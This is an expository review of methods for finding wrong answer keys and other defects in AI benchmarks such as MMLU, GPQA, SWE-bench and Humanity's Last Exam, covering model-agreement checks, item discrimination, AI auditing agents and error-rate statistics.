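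On 134 of the 1,500 questions (8.9%), every model whose answer the software could read chose the same option, which differed from the reference answer. Degtiarev and colleagues flag these questions for human review and do not count them as errors. This is right, because small models make many mistakes and tend to make the same ones. The flags were most common in questions about what is visible in the picture, where the models may have misread the image in the same way.

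The software that collects the answers can also distort an audit like this. An earlier version of the researchers' program filled in missing model answers from the key, so the models appeared to agree with it. When they fixed this, the number of unanimous rejections rose elevenfold.

#### A panel on GPQA

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers answer the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The panel unanimously disagreed with the key on six. Liu examined all six and counted none as a wrong key. Liu concluded that the models were right in two cases, where the grader had failed to recognise an equivalent answer, and that they had made a shared mistake in the other four.

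At least one of the four is doubtful. A chemistry question asks for an enthalpy of formation, the heat involved in forming a compound from its elements. The models all answered 1,900 kilojoules per mole, and the reference answer is 11.44 kilojoules per gram. Liu notes that these are the same quantity in different units. The models' answer is therefore also correct unless the question asks for a value per gram.

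Another case concerns the number of revolutions a particle makes in a synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. The models answered 2,500, but the reference answer is 3,536. These differ by a factor of √2, so the question writer and the models probably made different assumptions at one step of the calculation. Liu attributes the disagreement to an assumption the models shared. A physicist would have to check whether the question rules that assumption out.

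In one of the other two cases, the models gave the usual interpretation of a line in an astronomical spectrum instead of the more specific one in the key. In the other, they left out details of a molecule's three-dimensional structure that the key includes. These look more like real mistakes, but Liu judged mistakes mainly by the key itself, so the evidence would be stronger if chemists and physicists had solved the questions blind.

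Unanimous rejection was therefore a very good sign of a wrong key in Yue and Vance's audit and a poor one in Liu's. The formula suggests two reasons. Two experts had already checked each question in GPQA Diamond, so e was probably low. The questions were also much harder for Liu's models. The panel's most common answer matched the key on only 37% of them. In the MMLU audit, all 12 models agreed on a wrong answer for at most six of the more than 5,000 questions with right keys, or about 0.1%.

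#### How much shared mistakes matter

Liu gives a formula for the chance that M models all agree on one wrong answer:

sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ].

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, E is the average over all questions, and s is the chance that a model's wrong answer is the one other models also tend to give. The average matters because questions differ in difficulty. When one model gets a question wrong, the question is usually hard, so another model is more likely to get it wrong too.

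Suppose four models are each right 90% of the time and s = 0.7. If all questions were equally hard, the models would agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.7⁴ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.002%. But Liu measured an average correlation of 0.47 between the errors of models from different developers. With that correlation, Liu's model of question difficulty gives a probability of about 0.6%, more than 250 times as high.

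If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, this reduces the precision of a unanimous rejection from 99.9% to about 87%, assuming the models expose a wrong key only when all four give the right answer. That is still good, but about one flag in eight would be a false alarm, instead of fewer than one in a thousand. Weaker models would produce many more false alarms.

An auditor can reduce the problem by using different kinds of models. Asking one model many times is a poor substitute for asking several, because the correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from the same model and 0.52 between models from the same family. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers to a medical question often all agreed, but 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers, depending on the benchmark, did not match the reference answer, which may itself be wrong in some cases.

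The same researchers tried to tell the right unanimous answers from the wrong ones by asking the models the questions again. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. When they added documents with evidence against the shared answer, 14% to 27% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3% to 6% of the right ones. This difference could help an auditor decide which flags to check first, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

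Agreement among models is least informative when the answer is a matter of interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models and human raters read conversations between students and mathematics tutors and identified what had gone wrong for the student. The models agreed well with one another (α = 0.77), but their majority answer agreed less with the adjudicated human answers (κ = 0.57), and no better than the best single model did (κ = 0.60). The researchers conclude that the models share a bias. Some of the human answers may also have been wrong, since before adjudication the two human raters agreed with each other less than the models did.

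### Questions that strong candidates miss more than weak ones

Organisers of human exams have long used another statistical check for wrong answer keys. They calculate the correlation between success on a question and the total score (the *item-total correlation*, or *discrimination*, of the item). On a sound question, strong candidates do better than weak ones, so the correlation is positive. If it is negative, the organisers suspect that something is wrong with the question.

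If a question's key is wrong, the candidates who match it can easily have lower total scores than those who don't. Suppose a question has four options and a wrong one is marked as correct. Strong candidates know the right answer, so almost none of them match the key, while about a quarter of the weak candidates match it by guessing.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI models. It starts from the usual practice of summarising a model by its average score. If this score contains everything the test reveals about the model's ability, then a model with ability θ must answer a question of difficulty z correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(z − θ)). This is the *Rasch model*. The probability rises with ability on every question, so no question should be negatively correlated with another question or with the total score.

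The researchers used stored results for between 40 and 91 models on nine benchmarks to rank the questions by how poorly results on each one correlated with results on the others. Experts or other reviewers then examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were defective. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that other researchers had already cleaned up, the method revealed 16 more defective questions.

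The 84% covers every kind of defect, including ambiguous wording and faulty grading. For example, one GSM8K question asks how much someone paid for ice cream, and the grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". The researchers also reviewed the first 100 questions of GSM8K and found that about 30 were defective. Faulty grading caused 93% of these defects, and wrong reference answers caused about 3%, or one question.

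A sound question can also have a negative correlation if it tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. For example, a model trained mainly on Thai text might do badly on a general test but well on its one question about Thai grammar. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their rule fails when a benchmark measures several skills that don't correlate with one another. The rule is therefore less suitable for a very broad benchmark, unless the auditor analyses each subject separately.

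The method needs a wide range of models. Human exams may have thousands of candidates, but researchers rarely have results for more than 100 models, and many of those are similar. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. On GSM8K, the precision of the first 50 flags improved as they used more models, models from more developers, and larger models.

Item discrimination and unanimous rejection tend to find different errors. If every model rejects a key, strong and weak models score the same on that item, and the correlation cannot be calculated. Unanimous rejection finds exactly these items. If a few weak models match a wrong key by guessing, the rejection is no longer unanimous, but the correlation may turn negative. Some of the 51 known errors that the 12 models missed in the MMLU audit might have had negative correlations if Yue and Vance had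 included weaker models.

The three correlation measures that Truong and colleagues tested on GSM8K flagged different questions, and none found all 88 known errors. Using several measures together finds more errors but also gives experts more flagged questions to check. Once the models' answers are available, the calculation takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

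## Audits carried out by AI investigators

When a dozen models all reject a key, an auditor learns only that something may be wrong. An *AI investigator* is a model that examines one item at a time to find out what. It reads the question, the key and the grading rule, and in some systems also opens files, runs code or searches for sources. It then reports any suspected error and cites the evidence. For example, the research organisation FutureHouse checked questions in Humanity's Last Exam with an agent that searches the scientific literature, and Epoch AI used AI to help review FrontierMath.

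The main advantage of an AI investigator over a vote among models is that the investigator gives a reason. Suppose a question asks who a painting was made for, the reference answer is "royal palace", and 12 models answer "religious institution". With only the vote, a reviewer would still have to research the painting. If an investigator names the painting and the convent it was made for, the reviewer only has to look up one fact. An investigator can also find defects that never cause a rejection, such as a test that accepts incomplete solutions. But models can argue well for false claims, so people have to check a sample of the findings before anyone relies on the rest.

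### A system for auditing almost any benchmark

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, describe a system called ABA that they ran on 168 benchmarks without adapting its instructions to each one. It works as follows:

1. A collector agent downloads the benchmark's data and code. It writes a program that turns every task into a record with the question, the reference answer, and the locations of the solution and tests.
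2. An auditor agent, usually Claude Opus 4.7, opens one record in a fresh session and reads the files it points to.
3. The auditor looks for defects in the question, in the software and files that the task needs, and in the evaluation, which includes the key.
4. To rate a defect, it imagines giving the question alone to five competent people in the field. A defect is minor if they could work out what the task requires with some effort, and major if no amount of expertise would be enough.
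5. For each defect, it records a claim, the file containing the evidence, the likely effect on grading and a suggested repair.

The auditor's tools are for reading files, running commands and searching text. When a question tests factual knowledge, the auditor therefore relies mostly on what the model learned in training.

Of the 34,285 tasks, ABA marked 25.7% as having a major defect and another 15.1% as having only minor ones. The share with major defects ranged from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety benchmarks. These rates also count defects outside the answer key. Even in mathematics and science, where most items have a simple key, about two-thirds of the major defects were in the question.

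Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings, taken from 12 widely used benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73%, partly agreed with 18% and rejected 9%. If the 73% full-agreement rate held across all the benchmarks, roughly 19% of the tasks would have a confirmed major defect instead of 25.7%. However, the other 156 benchmarks may differ from these 12, and the reviewers were judging the auditor's arguments, which could have anchored them.

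One of the confirmed findings concerns a question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. The image is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* in Florence, which he painted for the Dominican convent of San Marco, but the answer key was "royal palace" in all three versions of the question.

The human reviewer rejected a finding about a task in Toolathlon, a benchmark of office-style work with software tools. The task is to fill in a spreadsheet about 20 AI models, with a link to a source for each, preferably an official page. The auditor objected that the only link the grader accepts for one of the models leads to a private user's copy of the software. As written, this objection looks about as well supported as the one about the fresco, so a reader could not easily tell the false alarm from the real defect without checking both.

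#### What the auditor missed

Wang and colleagues estimated recall by comparing ABA's findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, the current version of the command-line benchmark, had proposed without seeing the audit. The repairs covered 21 defects, of which ABA had found 14 exactly and three in part. For this test, the auditor also read records of models' attempts at the tasks.

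On the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited with and without those records, reading the task alone revealed on average only 53% of the major defects that the auditor found with the records. On SWE-bench Verified, ABA's audit without records marked 21 of the 500 tasks as having major defects and 36 as having minor ones. OpenAI's engineers had found 82 flawed tasks in the same benchmark, so ABA missed at least 25 of them.

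The audit costs about 60 cents per task, so a benchmark's builders could run it several times before release for less than one round of expert review. But a task may still be defective even if the audit finds no problem with it.

### Comparing the parts of a task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a narrower and simpler tool for tasks in which a model has to write or run a program. A single prompt gives the auditing model the instruction, the reference program, the grading script and a description of the software environment. The auditing model works out what the task requires, checks these four items against one another, merges duplicate findings and cites the lines that conflict.

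This approach can work even if the auditor couldn't solve the task, because the auditor can still see that two documents contradict each other. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks, one instruction names a file of heart recordings called `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference program reads a different file. Another instruction is to list drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grading script checks for names such as "Foscarnet", so a model that follows the instruction fails.

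The benchmark's authors and nine subject experts had already reviewed these tasks several times. They confirmed all 12 of the defects that Tu and colleagues reported to them. This is good evidence that the 12 are real, but it doesn't show how many defects BenchGuard missed, since the list included only defects the audit had found.

A set of 50 bioinformatics tasks from BixBench provides a better test of recall. Experts had independently revised 17 of the tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 defects. Five models each audited all the tasks. Together they identified 20 of the 24 defects exactly, while the best single model identified 13.

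The five models also reported a lot that the experts had not. Of their 383 findings, 272 did not match any expert revision, even in part. Tu and colleagues sorted these by hand:

| Kind of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about the grading with no demonstrated effect on a score | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the task already supplies | 44 |
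| Valid clarification that would not affect a score | 44 |
| Possible contradiction that would change an answer | 24 |

The 24 possible contradictions involve only five tasks, because several models flagged the same ones. One question is about jackdaws, but its answer seems to be for a zebra finch. In another task, the reference program drops two samples that aren't mentioned in the question. All five models flagged this, but the expert revisions didn't address it. The other 248 findings, or 65% of the total, were false alarms or too minor to affect scoring.

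That precision is low, but false alarms are quick to dismiss when each one cites a line of code. Running the models cost less than $15, and sorting the unmatched findings took under an hour. A false alarm about a research-level mathematics problem could take a specialist days to dismiss.

BenchGuard's results also provide little evidence about wrong keys. Of the 24 expert-identified defects, 21 were vague or incomplete instructions and only three were errors in the reference solution. Under its prompt, the auditor must also attribute a defect to the instruction whenever either the instruction or the solution could be at fault. Comparing the instruction, solution and grader is unlikely to reveal a mistake that appears in all three.

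### An audit of medical keys

The medical audit in *From Small to Large* covered questions that at least one of the 12 models got right, as well as those that every model missed. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 questions in shuffled order, without seeing how any model had answered. It saw the answer key from the start but had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then examined every flagged question. A flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

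Of 136 flags, 125 stood:

| Questions | Audited | Flagged | Flag stood | Key wrong | Key outdated | Another answer equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all 12 models | 107 | 68 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| Solved by all 12 models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor called the key wrong for only 22 of the 125 questions that every model missed. That is 17%, far below the 61% with any defect. The auditor flagged none of the 60 solved questions, which suggests that it does not object to keys at random. It may also have missed the same errors as the tested models because it knows the same things.

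The defending reviewer withdrew only 11 flags, or 8%. This could mean that the first round was accurate, or that one AI reviewer is easily persuaded by another. Either explanation fits the result, and no clinician checked whether the flags were correct. The researchers released the flagged questions with both reviewers' reasons so that clinicians can do so.

#### The effect on scores

Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points. Removing questions that a model failed always raises its score, so this increase is not evidence that the keys were wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, rose from 86.83% to 89.87% on the 2,951 remaining questions. The removed questions included 65 that every model had missed, and removing those alone would have raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score to 88.7%, even if all 65 keys were right.

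The ranking hardly changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash, previously tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro, moved slightly ahead of it, and the other models kept their places. Questions that every model misses cannot affect a ranking, so only the other 60 could have changed it.

The scores depend more on which questions the researchers removed. If they had removed only the 22 questions with wrong answer keys, no model could have gained more than about 0.7 points. Most of the reported gain therefore depends on counting ambiguous questions and questions with a second defensible answer as defective.

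### Investigators compared with engineers

OpenAI compared AI investigators with human reviewers on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 coding tasks that the company had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to select 286 tasks for review.

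Investigator agents then examined each selected task with access to the project's code. They could run the tests, study the failed attempts, and read nearby code to see whether a programmer could reasonably work out details missing from the instruction. After several independent runs, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

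Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They judged each task from its instruction, tests and reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Both lists come from the same 286 tasks, so they share at least 163 (200 + 249 − 286).

The two routes agreed less well on what was wrong. The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The largest difference was in tests that check too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. This was the category the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents' figure was 4.1%, or about 30. The agents may have found fewer because a model that passes such a test leaves no failure to investigate.

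OpenAI describes the agent route as conservative and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The engineers' higher count may be closer to the truth, but OpenAI does not report how often the engineers mistook sound tasks for broken ones. Neither route reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so any defects in those tasks would raise both figures. The agent route included a human decision, so the comparison does not show what the agents would have concluded on their own.

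An audit's result also depends on what counts as a defect and what evidence the investigator sees. When Wang and colleagues used ABA to audit the same 731 tasks without showing it models' attempts, it found major defects in 85 tasks and only minor ones in another 142. If only major defects count, 12% of the benchmark is defective, less than half the share OpenAI's agents found.

### Should models correct the keys that grade them?

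The main objection to these audits is that they are circular. A key is a fair test of a model only if it doesn't depend on that model's answers. If a benchmark's builders replace every key that an AI auditor rejects with the auditor's own answer, the auditor scores 100% however many mistakes it makes, and other models score higher the more often their answers match the auditor's. Deleting the rejected items instead also gives the auditor 100%.

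A milder version of the problem is harder to notice. Suppose all 1,000 keys in a benchmark are right, and two models each answer 900 questions correctly but make different mistakes. The first model is used to audit the benchmark. It flags 30 of the questions it got wrong, and the builders delete them. Its score rises to 900/970, or 92.8%. If the second model had answered 27 of those 30 correctly, its score is now 873/970, or 90.0%. The audit has created a gap of nearly three points between two models that had the same score.

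One reply is that a correction should rest on evidence rather than on the auditor's authority. In ScienceAgentBench, for example, the instruction and the program name different files no matter who noticed it. This works best when the auditor's reasons are easy to check. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, tested this with a system that rewrites a solution as small steps, each of which must be justified by a citation, a calculation or a fact from the question. Separate AI judges then check the steps.

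The researchers planted one error in each of 95 machine-written proofs. Judges who checked single steps caught 94.7% of the errors, while a judge who read the whole proof at once caught 83.2%. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, of which the step-by-step judges caught 29 of 32 and the other judge caught 20. This result is useful because hidden assumptions are common in flawed benchmark items, although the planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Evidence helps less when the dispute is about judgment. In the medical audit, 100 of the 125 flags concerned ambiguous questions or equally defensible answers, which no citation can fully settle.

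Using an auditor from a different model family prevents the most direct conflict of interest. The medical audit did this by using a Claude model as the auditor, since none of the 12 tested models was a Claude model. Using a different family does not prevent shared mistakes like those Liu found on GPQA. The flag was upheld for 59 of the 94 medical questions on which at least eight models had agreed on an answer other than the key. In 45 cases the reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer, which could reflect a shared misconception.

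Human adjudication avoids the circularity of using AI to audit AI benchmarks if the adjudicators know the subject and don't simply accept the auditor's argument. The ScienceAgentBench team checked and repaired defects that BenchGuard had flagged. Tu and colleagues report that most of the published scores then rose, by up to two points, but one fell from 43.1 to 41.2. It is mildly reassuring that the repairs did not only raise scores.

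In mathematics, a formal proof can remove the need to trust the auditor or the adjudicator about the derivation. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. However, Saldivar and Slivinski point out that the checker can accept a proof of the wrong theorem if someone has mistranslated the question. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original wording, and most questions outside mathematics have no formal version.

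#### Nine disputed answers

Saldivar and Slivinski also ran their system on 185 questions from the part of HLE-Verified that needed no correction or had the best-supported keys. It certified 105 answers, and 96 of them matched the key. Two AI graders, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, accepted the other nine as defensible, which would mean the system made no mistakes in the 105 answers.

A panel of four models then compared each of the nine answers with the key. The models voted once without knowing which answer was which and once with the answers labelled, and a verdict needed at least three votes. In both rounds, the panel sided with the system on two questions and with the key on one. The researchers classed the other six as ambiguous. With labels, one of those six gained a majority for the system's answer and another lost it. Two changes in nine questions is not negligible, though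 Saldivar and Slivinski consider the effect of the labels minimal.

The difference between nine and two arises partly because the models had different tasks. A grader can mark an answer as defensible without finding fault in the key, but a panel choosing between two answers needs a reason to prefer one. An audit that counts every defensible alternative as an error in the key would therefore report far more errors than one that counts only wrong keys.

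This audit has only some of the safeguards. Each disputed answer comes with a list of steps that an expert could check, but the graders and the panel were all models from the same two developers. Five of the nine questions are in mathematics, where a formal proof might settle a disputed calculation but not a disagreement about a convention or the meaning of a phrase. The researchers attribute many of these mismatches to such disagreements. The benchmark's builders have good reason to send all nine questions to experts, starting with the two whose keys the panel rejected twice, but they don't yet have enough evidence to change a key.

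## Why audits of Humanity's Last Exam gave different error rates

Auditors of Humanity's Last Exam counted different things, so their figures conflict much less than they appear to. Estimates of the share of faulty items include 15%, 18%, 25% and 29%. In another audit, reviewers confirmed only 27% of the items as originally published, but this does not mean that the other 73% are wrong.

### What an error rate measures

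An audit's error rate is the number of faulty items divided by the number checked. The rate depends on what counts as a fault, which items the auditors check, who judges them, and how many objections it takes to reject an item.

Suppose three experts check the same 100 items. All three accept 70 of them, one expert objects to 18, two object to eight, and all three object to four. If one objection is enough to count an item as an error, the error rate is 30%. If it takes a majority, the rate is 12%, and if it takes all three, 4%. Suppose also that, of the 12 items a majority rejected, five have wrong keys, four have ambiguous questions and three have bad rationales. The key error rate is then 5%, and 9% of items have a defect that can affect a score.

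When one objection is enough to reject an item, the error rate also rises with the number of reviewers. If each reviewer independently objects to 5% of sound items by mistake, three reviewers together reject 14% of them (1 − 0.95³).

Only a random sample gives a fair estimate of a whole benchmark's error rate. OpenAI's recheck of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the error rate it found is not a fair estimate for the full benchmark.

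Reviewers' own mistakes matter as well. Let p be the true share of faulty items, s the chance that the reviewers reject a faulty item, and f the chance that they reject a sound one. The share they reject is then r = ps + (1 − p)f, which gives

p = (r − f)/(s − f).

For example, if reviewers reject 29% of the items, catch 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones, the true error rate is (0.29 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or about 24%. If they wrongly reject 15% of the sound ones instead, the true error rate is about 19%.

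### Putting bounds on a rate

Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, a sample gives only an estimate. If a share p̂ of n randomly chosen items is faulty, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

If an auditor drew many samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. For an error rate of 15% in a sample of 200 items, the margin is about five percentage points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many items.

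The formula fails when the auditors find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to find the highest error rate at which a clean sample would still have a 5% chance. If the rate is p, the chance that n random items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, the rule of three.

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of bound. A language model turned existing mathematics problems into templates, each with one program that picks new numbers and another that computes the answer. The answer program had to reproduce the known answer to the original problem. Six PhD-level auditors then solved 209 new variants without seeing the code and compared their answers with the program's. They accepted all 209, so the upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/209), or 1.4%.

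However, the 209 variants come from only 149 original problems. Variants of the same problem share an answer program, so they are likely to be right or wrong together. If each problem counts only once, the bound rises to 2.0%.

Both bounds assume that the auditors would have noticed any error. If they noticed only 60% of errors, the 1.4% bound would become 2.4%. The bounds also apply only to this kind of variant. Cheng and colleagues used a similar method to create harder problems, which had no known answer to test the program against. The auditors initially accepted only 1,733 of these 2,299 problems (75%). Some of the rejected problems had programs that mishandled boundary cases, and others had wording that could be read in two ways. After repairs, the share accepted rose to 95%.

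If auditors check all N items, find E faulty and leave U unresolved, the true error rate lies between E/N and (E + U)/N, assuming their other verdicts are right. To narrow this range, they need more evidence about the unresolved items, since they have no more items to sample.

### How the organisers built the exam

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, offered $500,000 in prizes. They paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

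Contributors could submit only questions that leading models failed. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed this filter. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding more answer options.

In the first of two rounds of human review, one to three reviewers scored each question from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. The scores mainly reflected difficulty, originality and how much revision the question needed. Only a separate grade, "unsure", referred to whether the answer was right. Under the instructions, reviewers were to check that the answer "makes sense as a possible response to the question", but they could skip this check if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes.

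About 6,000 candidate questions remained after the first round. In the second round, the organisers and some of the most thorough reviewers chose the final questions, using the earlier feedback and a new scale that again mainly rated how difficult and interesting each question was. Neither round required anyone other than the author to solve a question.

After releasing the exam, the organisers checked each error the public reported, consulting the question's author where appropriate. They also removed questions that a web search could easily answer. Audits at different times may therefore have covered slightly different sets of questions.

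FutureHouse argues that the incentives caused many of the errors it found by encouraging trick questions. This is plausible, since question writers were paid for questions that models failed. But wrong reference answers could also get through without prize money, because the filter favoured questions that had them and reviewers did not have to check the answers.

### FutureHouse's audit of biology and chemistry

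In July 2025, FutureHouse reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only biology and chemistry questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. It noticed problems while testing its literature-search agents on the exam, then worked with experts in both fields to compare the answers and rationales with published evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* describes the method as human review combined with AI analysis.

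One disputed question shows why the AI tools needed expert help. It asks how long a pharmacist can keep using a single-dose ampule, a sealed glass container of medicine, after opening it in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour, and the question's author cites the American standard for preparing sterile medicines. FutureHouse read the standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials but not ampules, which pharmacists must use immediately. An independent expert agreed.

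FutureHouse also found a slide from a 2019 presentation that could give the impression that the limit covers ampules. It suspects that the slide misled the question writer, and says that AI research tools often reach the same wrong answer through it. Because the key and an AI tool's answer could both rest on that slide, agreement between them would not have been independent support for the key, and checking it required reading the standard itself.

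Another question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse cites papers, including one from 2002, that do not count oganesson as terrestrial matter. It also cites predictions that oganesson would be a solid, and arguments that it is too reactive to be a noble gas. If oganesson doesn't count, the answer is presumably radon, the rarest noble gas that occurs naturally.

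The ampule key seems to be wrong, and the evidence against it is an official standard, not a research paper. The oganesson key depends on an unusual reading of "terrestrial matter" and "noble gas", so the question is at least as much at fault as the key. FutureHouse's 29% therefore doesn't measure only wrong keys, although both items are clearly unsuitable for an exam that requires a single objective answer.

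#### The margin of error

FutureHouse describes the ±3.7 points as a 95% confidence interval, but that interval looks too narrow. By the usual formula, a margin that small around 29% would require about 580 items. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up only 18% of the exam, or about 450 items, and some of those include images.

There are two likely explanations. The experts may have checked more than half of the eligible items, which would make the margin smaller than the formula gives. Or 3.7 points may be the standard error, which is about half the margin of a 95% interval. The sample would then be about 150 items, and the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 36%.

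FutureHouse also published a "gold" set of 149 biology and chemistry questions that passed both its human and AI checks. This is only about a third of the exam's questions in these fields, far fewer than the 71% that did not conflict with the literature. A question's absence from the gold set does not mean that its reference answer is wrong, because some of the missing questions have images and others may have lacked enough support.

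### The maintainers' own checks

Phan and colleagues published their own estimates in a revision of their paper in September 2025. Before releasing the exam, they had recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full. When a student reported an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed.

After the first round of this audit, the organisers looked for similar problems elsewhere in the exam, such as open-ended questions and answers that relied on rounded numbers. They removed or revised those questions, audited a new sample, and estimated an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the whole public set.

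The revised paper reports 300 questions per sample, but the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports 200. The 95% interval around the 15.4% estimate is about 11% to 20% with 300 questions and 10% to 20% with 200. Neither sample size can produce exactly 15.4% (46 of 300 is 15.3%, and 31 of 200 is 15.5%), so the estimate may include some adjustment.

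#### From 25% to 18%

In response to FutureHouse, the maintainers also checked a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found a disagreement rate of about 18% when several experts reviewed each question and the author could reply. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%. Phan and colleagues consider this rule close to FutureHouse's method.

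The difference between the two rules explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. Only 72% of the questions with at least one objection (18/25) remained in dispute after the full process. If the same share of FutureHouse's objections remained, its rate would fall from 29% to about 21%. The remaining three-point gap is well within the likely sampling error.

The full process can correct a reviewer's mistake. In several cases, one reviewer knew of crucial evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. But the process also lets authors defend their own questions to organisers who want the benchmark to look sound, so the true error rate could be higher than 18%. FutureHouse's rate could instead be too high if its reviewers missed evidence that supported the reference answers.

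#### Unpublished knowledge and the most plausible option

The maintainers give two other reasons why outside reviewers might reject a correct reference answer. One is that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, so their answers may be hard to find in published work. This is a fair reason not to call such an answer wrong, but it also makes the answer hard for anyone else to confirm. The exam's rules required answers that experts in the field would accept, and experts have little reason to accept a result that only the contributor has seen.

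The other reason is that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the options. This is a good defence of one question FutureHouse criticised, about what adult snakeflies eat. The reference answer is nectar. FutureHouse found no good evidence that snakeflies eat nectar, but according to the question's author, most of the other options involve species found only in New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies. That leaves fungus as the only alternative, so nectar could be the best choice even if the evidence for it is weak.

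FutureHouse's objection also shows the difference between a lack of support and a direct conflict. Finding no record of snakeflies eating nectar does not prove that no such record exists. This defence doesn't apply to the ampule and oganesson questions, which, like about three-quarters of the exam's questions, have no options to choose from.

### HLE-Verified

Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, tried to check all 2,500 questions. They worked in two stages.

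In the first stage, outside experts judged each item's question, answer and rationale separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then weighed this evidence and accepted an item only if its question and answer both seemed sound and there was no serious risk of ambiguity. They accepted 668 items without changes.

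In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to items that seemed fixable, staying as close as possible to what the original question was meant to test. AI models suggested further repairs. Internal experts chose or combined the proposals, and the repaired items went through another check. This produced 1,143 revised items, and the other 689 remained uncertain.

#### Why the other 73% are not all wrong

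The 668 verified items are 27% of the exam. Many of the other 73% have correct answer keys, partly because a revision could change only the rationale, which isn't used in grading.

The uncertain items are not known to be wrong either. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, and computer science, where experts can settle most disputes. The team generally left doubtful items from the remaining fields in the uncertain group. Those fields, which are engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the "other" category, make up about 22% of the exam, or 550 questions. Of their items that failed the first stage, reviewers marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters as having uncertain answers and fewer than 30% as having valid ones.

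Biology and medicine allow a rough comparison with FutureHouse. Of the items in this category that failed the first stage, 38.2% had an invalid answer. If 27% of the category passed the first stage, as in the whole exam, about 28% of the category's answers were invalid (0.73 × 38.2%). This is close to FutureHouse's 29%, but the pass rate for biology and medicine may have differed.

#### How much the scores rose

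Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The table shows the gains in percentage points. "Revised items" here means only those whose question or answer changed. The last column, calculated from their unrounded results, divides the overall gain by the gain on the revised items.

| Model | Original score, all items | Gain, all items | Gain, revised items | Ratio of the two gains |
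|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 7.8 | 29.9 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 7.9 | 30.1 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 10.0 | 38.0 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 8.8 | 34.0 | 26% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 8.2 | 34.3 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 11.5 | 39.6 | 29% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 9.1 | 34.8 | 26% |

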